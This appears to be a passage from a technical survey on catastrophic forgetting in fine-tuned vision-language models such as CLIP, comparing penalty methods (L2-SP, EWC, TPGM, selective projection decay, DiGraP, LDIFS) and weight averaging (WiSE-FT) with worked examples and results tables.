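The losses on MTIL also grow unevenly. In order I, training on Aircraft alone lowered accuracy on Caltech101 by 21.3 points, while accuracy on SUN397, averaged over all ten stages before training on it, fell by 19.2. In order II, training on Cars alone lowered accuracy on Food by only 2.6 points, and accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the stages after Cars and Food, did not fall. Accuracy on Pets, whose average also includes the stage after MNIST, fell by 31.1 points. These are different test sets, but the jump suggests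 that training on handwritten digits caused much of the loss.

Zheng and colleagues give stage-by-stage results for ZSCL\*, a version of their method that combines distillation from the original CLIP with weight averaging, but not for plain fine-tuning. The table gives four consecutive stages in order I. An asterisk marks a dataset that the model had not yet trained on.

| After training on | Aircraft | Flowers | Oxford Pets | Stanford Cars | SUN397 |
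|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 53.0 | 96.1 | 83.3* | 51.7* | 67.9* |
| MNIST | 34.2 | 66.3 | 50.4* | 24.4* | 55.0* |
| Oxford Pets | 42.4 | 87.5 | 94.4 | 39.0* | 61.4* |
| Stanford Cars | 44.2 | 92.4 | 93.9 | 88.4 | 65.1* |

Training on MNIST lowered every score in the table, and accuracy on Cars fell by more than half. Two tasks later, accuracy on Flowers had recovered most of what it lost, without any further training on flower images. The knowledge needed to tell species apart was therefore probably still in the model but misaligned. The distillation in ZSCL\* pulls the model back towards the original CLIP during every task, so a model trained with plain fine-tuning might recover less.

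More recent methods avoid most of these losses. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds small modules to a frozen CLIP and reports a Transfer score of 69.3% and a Last score of 89.0% in order I. Even unconstrained sequential training does not always cause a loss. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot policies fine-tuned in sequence with reinforcement learning kept strong zero-shot ability.

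### The effect of task order

Order II scored ten points lower than order I on Last, although both used the same datasets and the same amount of training on each. Two orders are too few to tell why. Sun and colleagues used eight orders, made by repeatedly moving the first dataset to the end of the sequence.

Two of these orders differ only in the position of EuroSAT. The scores are for plain fine-tuning, and both kinds of loss are in percentage points.

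| Position of EuroSAT | Final accuracy | Zero-shot loss | Forgetting of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78.0% | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Last | 68.7% | 16.5 | 19.2 |

Of the eight orders, the one with EuroSAT first had the least forgetting and the highest final accuracy. The one with EuroSAT last had the most forgetting and the lowest final accuracy, but also the smallest zero-shot loss. This is likely because training on satellite images harms accuracy on the other seven datasets wherever it comes in the sequence. If it comes first, the harm counts as zero-shot loss, and later training on those datasets can repair it. If it comes last, the harm counts as forgetting, and no later training can repair it. The comparison is not exact, because moving EuroSAT also changes which seven datasets go into each average.

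Sun and colleagues propose that training early on textures (DTD) helps the model with later tasks. Their evidence comes from their constrained method, whose zero-shot loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 points across the eight task orders. Repeating one order with seven random seeds gave a range of 0.36 to 0.85, so the differences between orders could be due to chance.

The similarity between old and new classes may matter more than any one dataset's position in the sequence. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the class probabilities for images of old classes before and after an update. They changed most for images far from their own class's text vector and closer to the boundary with other classes. For example, a photograph of a husky that looks like a wolf would be at risk of misclassification if the next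 task included wolves.

Part of their explanation is a short calculation. Let m be the score of the old class minus the score of a new one. The probability of the old class, when the model chooses between the two, is P = σ(m/τ), where σ is the logistic function and τ is a fixed scale. If an update changes m by a small amount Δm, then

ΔP ≈ P(1 − P) · Δm/τ.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an image on the boundary, where P = 0.5, and about 0.05 for an image with P = 0.95, so the same change in the scores moves the probability about five times as much on the boundary. He and colleagues also argue that the scores themselves change more there, because images near the boundary share visual features with the new classes. They compare probabilities, which would change more near the boundary even if every score moved equally, so their measurements cannot separate the two effects.

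### When the model does not know the task

MTIL makes classification easier by specifying which dataset each image comes from, so the model chooses only among that dataset's classes. For a pet image, it never has to rule out a car or a doughnut. *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a stricter setting, X-TAIL (Cross-domain Task-Agnostic Incremental Learning), in which the model chooses among the classes of all datasets, including those it has not yet trained on. X-TAIL drops CIFAR-100 because many of its classes also occur in other datasets, which leaves ten datasets with 1,100 classes. The original experiments used 16 training images per class.

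With the tasks in alphabetical order, LwF lowered CLIP's Transfer score from 62.4% to 47.7%. With the tasks in another order, LwF finished with a Last score of 55.4%, below the 58.5% of a model that was never fine-tuned.

iCaRL kept a Transfer score of 61.7% in the alphabetical order, almost as high as the original, but it did so by learning very little. Its accuracy on Aircraft rose only from 23.5% to 25.5%, and its Last score was 64.0%, compared with 80.1% for a model trained on all ten datasets together. A high Transfer score is therefore only meaningful alongside the Last score.

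Sun and colleagues tested the original CLIP with and without the dataset's name on their eight datasets, which have 694 classes in total. Removing the name lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 32.8% on EuroSAT and from 44.4% to 36.5% on DTD, but by less than one point on each of the other six. It hardly changed the losses from plain fine-tuning. Average zero-shot loss rose from 21.2 to 21.4 points, and forgetting from 12.0 to 12.6.

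Woo, Park and Kim (2026), in *COMET*, ran X-TAIL with the full training sets, and LwF still performed poorly. Its average accuracy on EuroSAT before training on that dataset was 7.6%, compared with 37.4% for the original CLIP. Guessing among the ten EuroSAT classes would give about 10%, but in X-TAIL the model can also choose classes from other datasets, such as flowers and aircraft.

Woo and colleagues also applied plain sequential fine-tuning to four datasets far from everyday photographs: Covid-19 scans, two sets of tissue images and one of electron microscope pictures. On the three datasets that count towards Transfer, fine-tuning reduced average accuracy from the original CLIP's 18.9% to 10.6%. Accuracy on the second tissue dataset fell from 15.6% to 0.0% before the model trained on it. The model had just trained on the first tissue dataset, so it probably labelled the new images with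 class names it had already learned. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on the first tissue dataset was 5.4%, compared with 16.3% before any training.

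## Penalties on distance from the original weights

Penalty methods limit drift by adding a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from the original weights θ0. Training then changes a weight only where doing so reduces the loss on the new task by more than it increases the penalty. The simplest penalty needs no data from the original training and doesn't slow down the finished model. However, moving the weights the same distance in different directions can do very different amounts of damage, and most refinements of the method try to correct for this.

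### L2-SP and ordinary weight decay

Many training programs already use weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² that pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that the original weights are a better reference point than zero for a pre-trained network. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), is

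(α/2)‖θ − θ0‖².

A new classification head has no original weights, so it gets ordinary weight decay with a strength of its own.

The two penalties differ most for weights that matter little to the new task. Suppose the new loss has curvature h along one weight and is lowest at θ\*. With each penalty, training ends at

L2-SP: (hθ\* + αθ0) / (h + α), weight decay: hθ\* / (h + α).

If the original value is 2, the new optimum is 2.2, and h and α are both 1, L2-SP ends at 2.1. Weight decay ends at 1.1, which is 0.9 below the original value, even though the new optimum is 0.2 above it. If h is zero, changing the weight doesn't affect the loss on the new task. L2-SP then leaves the weight at 2, while weight decay slowly shrinks it to zero.

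Li and colleagues tested both penalties on ResNet classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a dataset of scene images. After fine-tuning, they put the original classification head back and measured the drop in accuracy on the original task. The last column of the table gives results for a weighted version of L2-SP, which is explained in the next part.

| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Drop on old task, weight decay | Drop, L2-SP | Drop, weighted L2-SP |
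|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors (67 kinds of room) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP improved performance on the new task as well as preserving performance on the old one. The training sets had at most 100 images per class, so staying near the original weights probably reduced overfitting. On Caltech 256, the gain on the new task fell from 2.0 to 1.1 points when the number of images per class doubled.

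*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, tested a penalty on weight drift as a baseline for its own method and found a less consistent benefit. Its ResNet-50 started with 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

| New task | ImageNet after plain fine-tuning | ImageNet with penalty | New task, plain | New task, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 | 47.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
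| Flowers102 | 6.7 | 62.9 | 92.7 | 91.7 |

The penalty recovered more than half of the zero-shot ability lost in fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and Flowers102, but very little of what was lost in fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. It also barely reduced performance on CIFAR-10 itself, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more zero-shot ability. Someone who tunes the penalty's strength only for performance on the new task would have no reason to try a stronger one.

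### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any weight, although the quadratic model of the old loss shows that some movements do far more damage than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) sets a separate price for each weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it for networks that learn task A and then task B. While training on B, the network minimises

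L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where θ_A holds the weights after task A and Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to that task. For a fine-tuned foundation model, θ_A is θ0.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For the data of both tasks, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last does not depend on θ. All the information about A is therefore in the middle term. No one can compute that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on θ_A. The curve is narrow for weights that task A constrains tightly and wide for the others. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its value in θ_A.

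The importance Fᵢ is the Fisher information of the weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it as the average over the old data of

(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²,

the squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the label y to that weight. Li and colleagues average over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities instead of using the true labels.

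A model with one weight shows what this measures. Let the probability of class 1 be p = σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function. The derivative of the log-probability is (1 − p)x if the label is 1 and −px if it is 0. Squaring these and averaging them with probabilities p and 1 − p gives

F = p(1 − p)x².

A weight counts as important if it multiplies a large input or if the model's prediction is uncertain. Near a minimum of the loss, Fisher information approximates the curvature, but it requires only first derivatives and is never negative. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries for the 151 million weights of CLIP ViT-B/32, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

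Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, performance on the first task dropped quickly once the network moved on to the next. A penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second one properly. With EWC, the network learned the later tasks and still performed well on the earlier ones.

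### A two-weight comparison

A small example shows how much the weighting can help. Suppose the old loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the new loss has curvature 1 along both. The weights start at (0, 0), and the new optimum is (1, 1):

old loss = ½(100θ₁² + θ₂²), new loss = ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²].

With a plain penalty of strength λ, both weights end at 1/(1 + λ). If the penalty uses the old curvatures as its importances, the first weight ends at 1/(1 + 100λ) and the second at 1/(1 + λ). The strengths in the table give all three penalties the same new-task loss.

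| Penalty | Final weights | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 50.5 |
| Plain, λ ≈ 1.8 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| Correct importances, λ = 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Importances swapped, λ = 0.1 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.42 | 41 |

The plain penalty holds both weights back equally. With the correct importances, the sensitive weight hardly moves and the other goes most of the way, which reduces the old loss by a further factor of nearly eight. Swapping the importances makes the old loss more than six times as high as with the plain penalty, so using badly estimated importances can be worse than penalizing all weights equally.

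### Estimating importance without the old data

A correct estimate of CLIP's Fisher information would require some of its original training data, which are not public. A small sample might be enough. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images gave a stable estimate for networks trained on CIFAR-10, although CLIP's much broader training data might require more. CLIP was also trained without a fixed set of labels y, so anyone estimating its Fisher information has to choose which captions or classes to use.

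One substitute is a public set of captioned images, but this protects only the abilities used on those images. Another is the new task's own data, which are always available but show which weights matter to the new task rather than to the original abilities. In the two-weight example, the new loss has curvature 1 along both weights, so this method would give them equal importance and the penalty would reduce to the plain one.

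The weighted penalty often helps little, even with the right data. Li and colleagues computed Fisher information on the actual pre-training images, and the weighting reduced the drop on the old task by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. It did not improve accuracy on the new task. They suggest that a parameter's importance to the old task is not relevant to performance on the new one. This explains why accuracy on the new task did not improve, but not why the weighting helped so little on the old one.

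One reason may be that plain L2-SP had already prevented most of the loss. Another likely reason is that the diagonal approximation ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old loss is 50(θ₁ − θ₂)². Changing both weights by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so moving to the new optimum at (1, 1) would not harm the old task. But the curvature along each weight separately is 100, so EWC ​heavily penalizes changes to either one. With λ = 0.1, it stops them at (0.09, 0.09).

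Fisher information also measures a weight's importance only at the starting weights, θ0. In the one-weight model, a confident prediction with θx = 5 has p = 0.993 and F = 0.0066x². If training moves the weight until p = 0.5, F rises to 0.25x², about 38 times as much. A weight can therefore look unimportant at θ0 and become important during fine-tuning.

### Learning a limit for each layer

Setting one limit per layer is a compromise between a single strength for the whole model and a separate importance for every weight. The difficulty is choosing the limits. A base-size vision transformer has 154 groups of weights, so even two options per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, learn the limits during fine-tuning. Their method, TPGM, gives each layer a radius γ, the greatest distance it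 may move from its original weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the radii to lower the loss on validation images from the new task.
3. Pull each layer that has moved too far back to its radius:

θ̃ = θ0 + (θ − θ0) / max(1, ‖θ − θ0‖/γ).

For example, if a layer has moved a distance of 5 and its radius is 2, the third step keeps 40% of the change. With the same radius, a layer that has moved a distance of 1 stays where it is. The radii start near zero and grow where more movement reduces the validation loss. They must be learned on separate images because a larger radius would almost always reduce the loss on the training images.

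Tian and colleagues support this with a bound for a linear model. Suppose the projection keeps a fraction α of the change, and the original weights are a distance ε from the ideal ones. The expected error is then at most

(1 − α)ετ + (ε + α‖θ − θ0‖)τ⊥,

where τ and τ⊥ are the average sizes of the parts of a test input inside and outside the span of the training data. Keeping more of the change reduces the first term and raises the second. If the original weights are already good, ε is small and a smaller α is better. They argue that this is why early layers, which learn general features, should move less. The bound is only a rough guide, however. It is a straight line in α, so it is always lowest when the projection keeps either all of the change or none of it.

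One experiment fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 on DomainNet photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art of the same classes. Another fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B on ImageNet and tested it on three shifted versions of that dataset.

| Method | DomainNet photographs | Four other styles | ImageNet | Three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 67.7 | 44.3 |
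| Plain fine-tuning | 80.9 | 34.2 | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| TPGM | 83.6 | 39.7 | 84.2 | 48.6 |

L2-SP gained four points on the shifted DomainNet images but nothing on the shifted ImageNet sets. Tian and colleagues suspect that L2-SP does not fit well with the usual training recipe for transformers.

TPGM scored eight points higher than plain fine-tuning on the shifted ImageNet sets. In that experiment, however, TPGM applied the projection only once, after fine-tuning had finished, so the gain is not really evidence for constraining the training. The projection set how much of each layer's change to keep, which amounts to averaging the original and fine-tuned weights with a separate ratio for each layer.

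On DomainNet, TPGM applied the projection at every step. Trained on only a tenth of the photographs, it reached 73.2% accuracy on photographs and 30.4% on the other styles, compared with 57.4% and 19.1% for plain fine-tuning. But training only the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, did nearly as well, at 71.0% and 30.0%, so any strong restriction may help when there are so few images.

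In both models, the learned limits were tighter for early layers than for later ones. This agrees with Xia's finding that training only CLIP's last block did less damage than full fine-tuning. But TPGM learns these limits only from validation images for the new task, so it doesn't directly protect performance on other tasks.

### Pulling back only when the gradient agrees

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, proposed a simpler method that needs no validation images during training. Selective projection decay checks each layer at each step and pulls it back only under a certain condition. Let g be the gradient of the new-task loss and d = θ − θ0 the layer's displacement so far. The method computes

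c = −g · d.

If c is positive, following the gradient takes the layer further from its original weights, and the method leaves the step alone. If c is negative, the gradient favours moving back. The method then takes the weights θ̃ that the optimiser has just produced and changes them to

θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ0),

where r is the increase in the layer's distance from θ0 during this step, divided by its new distance. If the distance has not increased, r is zero.

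The distance can increase even when the current gradient would move the weights back, because Adam, the usual optimiser, carries momentum from earlier steps. Suppose momentum takes a layer from distance 2 to 2.5. Then r = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With λ = 1, the pull returns the layer to distance 2, and with λ = 1.5 it brings the layer to 1.75.

The condition is derived from how the loss would change if L2-SP were slightly stronger. A negative c means the loss would fall. The method therefore pulls a layer back toward its original weights when doing so should also help the new task, which may be why it rarely reduces accuracy on that task.

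Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B model on each of DomainNet's six styles in turn and tested it on the other five. Selective projection decay had higher average accuracy than plain fine-tuning on the other styles in all six cases, and higher accuracy on the training style in five. When trained on photographs, for example, the model scored 87.1% on photographs and averaged 45.9% on the other styles with selective projection decay, compared with 84.8% and 39.3% with plain fine-tuning and 82.3% and 37.3% with L2-SP.

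They also varied the strength of each penalty in models trained on clip art and recorded how far the weights had moved.

| Method | Distance from θ0 | Clip art | Four other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| Selective, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models perform better on shifted data when they stay closer to their original weights, and distance and performance had a correlation of −0.96 across the runs of their own method. This is not a general rule, because L2-SP reduced the distance by more than 40% without any gain on the other styles, while the selective method reached the same distance and gained four points. How the weight changes are spread across the layers seems to matter more than their total size.

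Selective projection decay scored 84.2% on ImageNet and averaged 50.1% on four shifted versions of it. L2-SP scored 83.4% and averaged 46.1%, while plain fine-tuning scored 83.7% and averaged 46.0%. The original model had averaged 48.6% on the shifted versions, so of the three methods, only selective projection decay improved on that average.

### Removing the outward part of the gradient

Directional gradient projection, or DiGraP, acts in exactly the opposite case. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat the new-task loss and the distance from θ0 as two objectives to minimise together. The gradient of ½‖θ − θ0‖² is the displacement d. If g · d is negative, the two objectives conflict, because a step that lowers the new loss takes the layer further from its original weights. The method then replaces the gradient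 with

g′ = g − ω (g · d / ‖d‖²) d,

which removes a fraction ω of the part that points along d. If g · d is zero or positive, the gradient stays as it is. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round and contradicts its own equations.)

Suppose a layer's displacement is (3, 0) and the next step would add (1, 1), taking it to (4, 1), a distance of 4.1 from the original weights. With ω = 1, the method removes the whole outward part of the step, so the layer goes to (3, 1), a distance of 3.2. The layer can still move at right angles to its displacement, so its distance can grow slowly even at full strength. The result is the same as L2-SP with a strength of −ω(g · d)/‖d‖², recalculated for each layer at every step.

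The fraction ω is also learned. It starts at zero, so training begins as plain fine-tuning. It then falls if moving further from the original weights would still lower the training loss, and rises if it would not. The user sets only how fast ω changes. In one test, varying this rate from 0.01 to 100 changed accuracy on the training data by less than 0.3 points and accuracy on shifted data by about 1.2 points.

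Huang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on images without text and fine-tuned it on the DomainNet photographs. DiGraP averaged 38.0% accuracy on four other styles, compared with 34.5% for plain fine-tuning, 36.2% for L2-SP and 36.9% for TPGM. On photographs, the four methods' accuracies were within about a point of each other.

Selective projection decay restrains a layer when the gradient points back towards θ0, while DiGraP restrains it when the gradient points away. Both methods improve on L2-SP in their own tests, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to either condition. The benefit may come from varying the pull towards θ0 across layers and over time, regardless of the rule used. A control experiment that applied the same amount of pull to randomly chosen layers would help settle this.

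Their other experiments used PaliGemma, a model with three billion weights that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning with LoRA on one set of questions, accuracy on six closely related sets was 75.1% for plain fine-tuning and 75.9% for DiGraP. On three more distant sets, plain fine-tuning scored 37.8% and DiGraP 38.8%. The original model had scored 45.7% on the related sets and 20.1% on the distant ones, so plain fine-tuning had caused no average loss for DiGraP to prevent. A method with stronger constraints reached 42.0% on the distant sets but was 5.6 points less accurate than DiGraP on the training task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DiGraP is weak on distant shifts because it constrains the model only lightly.

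Most of the evidence for TPGM, selective projection decay and DiGraP comes from tests under distribution shift, which do not show whether these methods preserve accuracy on other tasks.

### Testing the penalty on unrelated tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 with six existing methods on each of ten datasets: Stanford Cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, MNIST, RESISC45, SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and ImageNet. After each run, they measured the change in linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets, excluding ImageNet.

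Two of the six methods used L2-SP on the image encoder, with a head initialized from either CLIP's text vectors or a linear probe. The last two rows of the table show LDIFS, a penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues designed after seeing how L2-SP performed. The first two columns of numbers are averages over the ten fine-tuning tasks. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other tasks | Change on other tasks after SVHN |
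|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 92.2 | −5.1 | −10.7 |
| FLYP-CE | 91.7 | −3.9 | −10.4 |
| Full fine-tuning from text vectors | 91.9 | −4.4 | −11.1 |
| LP-FT | 91.6 | −2.6 | −8.7 |
| L2-SP from text vectors | 90.8 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| L2-SP from a linear probe | 90.7 | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| LDIFS from text vectors | 92.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| LDIFS from a linear probe | 91.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

L2-SP reduced the drop in accuracy on other tasks for nine of the ten fine-tuning tasks when the head was initialized from text vectors. The exception was DTD, where the drop grew from 3.0 to 3.7 points. Initializing the head from a linear probe helped further, and average accuracy on other tasks then rose slightly above the original model's.

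However, L2-SP was about one point less accurate on the new task on average, and the drop was much larger on some datasets. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.0% on DTD with the text-based head, and from 98.5% to 95.0% on GTSRB with the probe-based head. Li and colleagues had found that the same penalty improved accuracy on new tasks, but they compared it with ordinary weight decay and used small training sets.

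During fine-tuning on EuroSAT, L2-SP with a probe-based head lost accuracy on other tasks early on and later regained much of it. The weights and features also moved away from those of the original model and then partly returned. This is probably because the gradient of the new loss is large at first and outweighs the penalty. Once the model has fitted the training images, that gradient is small, and the penalty can undo changes that the new task does not need.

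### Weight distance as a proxy

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that what matters is how the model responds to its inputs, and that distance between weights is only a stand-in for this. Very different weights can produce the same outputs. In the model f(x) = vbx, for example, the weights (v, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same answer for every x, but L2-SP penalises a move from one to the other. L2-SP may also block changes that the new task needs while allowing small changes that damage old abilities, as with the sensitive weight in the earlier two-weight example.

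Their alternative, LDIFS, penalises changes in the features. Its loss is

L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ; θ) − Φ(xᵢ; θ0)‖²,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on the new task and each xᵢ is one of its training images. The vector Φ joins features from several layers of the image encoder. Using only the last layer worked much less well. The method needs the original model's features for every training image, but it needs no images from elsewhere.

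The weights of the LDIFS models moved further from θ0 than those of the L2-SP models, but their features changed less. The LDIFS models also lost less accuracy on other tasks and were more accurate on the new one, which fits the argument that weight distance is a poor target for a penalty. LDIFS also limited feature changes on images outside the fine-tuning data. After a model was fine-tuned on EuroSAT with LDIFS, its features for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs stayed close to the original ones.

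The pattern held for other models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five other datasets. For CLIP ViT-B/16, probe accuracy on those datasets fell by 2.9 points with plain fine-tuning and by 1.0 with L2-SP, but rose by 0.1 with LDIFS. ImageNet accuracy was 85.2% with both plain fine-tuning and LDIFS, but 83.1% with L2-SP. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones of the same type.

These results come from linear probes, so a user who relies on text prompts could see larger losses. Because LDIFS keeps the image vectors near their original positions, it should also limit their misalignment with the text vectors, but the probe results do not measure this.

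L2-SP was less reliable when Mukhoti and colleagues trained on several tasks in a row. Each of their three sequences started with SVHN, continued with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Stanford Cars, and ended with RESISC45. The table gives the difference between the final model's probe accuracy and the best accuracy at any earlier point in the CIFAR-100 sequence, for heads initialized from text vectors.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Six datasets outside the sequence |
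|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −7.3 | −7.2 | −4.7 |
| L2-SP | −11.4 | −3.5 | −1.6 |
| LDIFS | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

L2-SP preserved performance on the datasets outside the sequence but lost more performance on SVHN than plain fine-tuning did, possibly because the penalty kept pulling the weights towards the original CLIP model, which had not yet learned to read house numbers. In the other two sequences, L2-SP kept slightly more SVHN performance than plain fine-tuning, so its effect on SVHN may depend on the tasks that follow.

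## Averaging the original and the fine-tuned weights

Anyone who uses L2-SP has to choose its strength before training, and trying another strength means training again. Weight averaging leaves the choice until afterwards. The user fine-tunes the model without constraints, keeps a copy of the original weights θ0, and picks a point on the straight line between them and the fine-tuned weights θ1:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

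Every weight has the same mixing coefficient α, so at α = 0.5 a weight that fine-tuning changed from 2 to 3 becomes 2.5. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this averaging for CLIP and called it WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The averaged model is the same size as the original, so it takes no more compute to run. The table gives the accuracy of WiSE-FT for the ViT-L/14@336px model, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

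| α | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

With α = 0.5, the averaged model is more accurate than either the original or the fine-tuned model on both tests. It beats the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points under distribution shift. Averaging recovers the most accuracy on ImageNet-A, where it raises the fine-tuned model's 65.4% to 79.9%.

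Wortsman and colleagues found gains on six other shifted test sets, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. With α = 0.5, accuracy under shift was between 1.7 and 23.2 points higher than after plain fine-tuning, and accuracy on the training distribution fell by at most 0.3 points. Averaging often helped on the fine-tuning task itself, raising accuracy from 81.9% to 84.6% on DTD and from 91.6% to 93.3% on Stanford Cars.

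### Choosing the mixing coefficient

The best α depends on the test set. ImageNet accuracy peaks between 0.6 and 0.7, and average accuracy on the shifted sets peaks at 0.35. The peak also varies among the shifted sets. It falls between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R and at 0.5 for ImageNetV2.

A user normally has held-out images only from the new task, and accuracy on these differs little from one α to another. Between α = 0.45 and α = 0.9, ImageNet accuracy stays within half a point, while accuracy on the shifted sets falls from 77.2% to 71.2%. Picking the α with the highest ImageNet accuracy would lose between 1.4 and 2.5 points on the shifted sets. Tuning the learning rate on the new task alone has the same problem.

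Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on. In their CLIP experiments, this value performed within 0.4 points of the best single value on the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift. For a larger model pre-trained on labelled photographs, however, they highlight α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points under shift and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

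Testing another α requires one evaluation and no training, so the search takes little compute once suitable test images exist. Averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less critical. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 model at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵, which badly damages accuracy under distribution shift. Averaging its weights with the original ones at different values of α gave models as good as or better than any they got by changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of an L2-SP penalty.

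The formula also allows α above 1, which continues past the fine-tuned weights in the same direction. *OPDArena* (2026) tried values up to 2 on language models. This often lowered accuracy on the training task and worsened the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning.

### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. The tiny network f(x) = vbx outputs x when its weights (v, b) are (1, 1), and also when they are (−1, −1). Their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have a vast number of different weight settings that compute the same function, and two training runs from different random starting points generally end in different ones. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the average of two such networks did no better than guessing.

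When two networks share part of their training, however, the same earlier work found that the straight line between their weights often passes only through models with low loss, a property called linear mode connectivity. This also holds for two models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. WiSE-FT goes further by using the pre-trained model itself, which has never been trained on the new task, as one end of the line. This only makes sense for a model like CLIP that can already do the task to some degree.

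Linear mode connectivity in the strict sense compares two models of similar accuracy. When the ends differ, Wortsman and colleagues use a looser condition:

accuracy of θ(α) ≥ (1 − α) · accuracy of θ0 + α · accuracy of θ1.

The right-hand side is the accuracy a user would expect from keeping both models and tossing a weighted coin to choose between them for each image. With a fair coin, that would be 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, compared with 86.8% and 76.9% for the averaged weights. The condition held for every α tested, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

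The small size of the weight changes helps explain this. Suppose fine-tuning moves (v, b) from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), so that the output for x = 1 goes from 1 to 1.32. The averaged weights are (1.1, 1.05) and give 1.155, while averaging the two outputs gives 1.16, which is almost the same. The gap is a quarter of the product of the two weight changes, so it shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. Near θ0, averaging the weights is therefore roughly equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs, which is an old and reliable way to improve accuracy.

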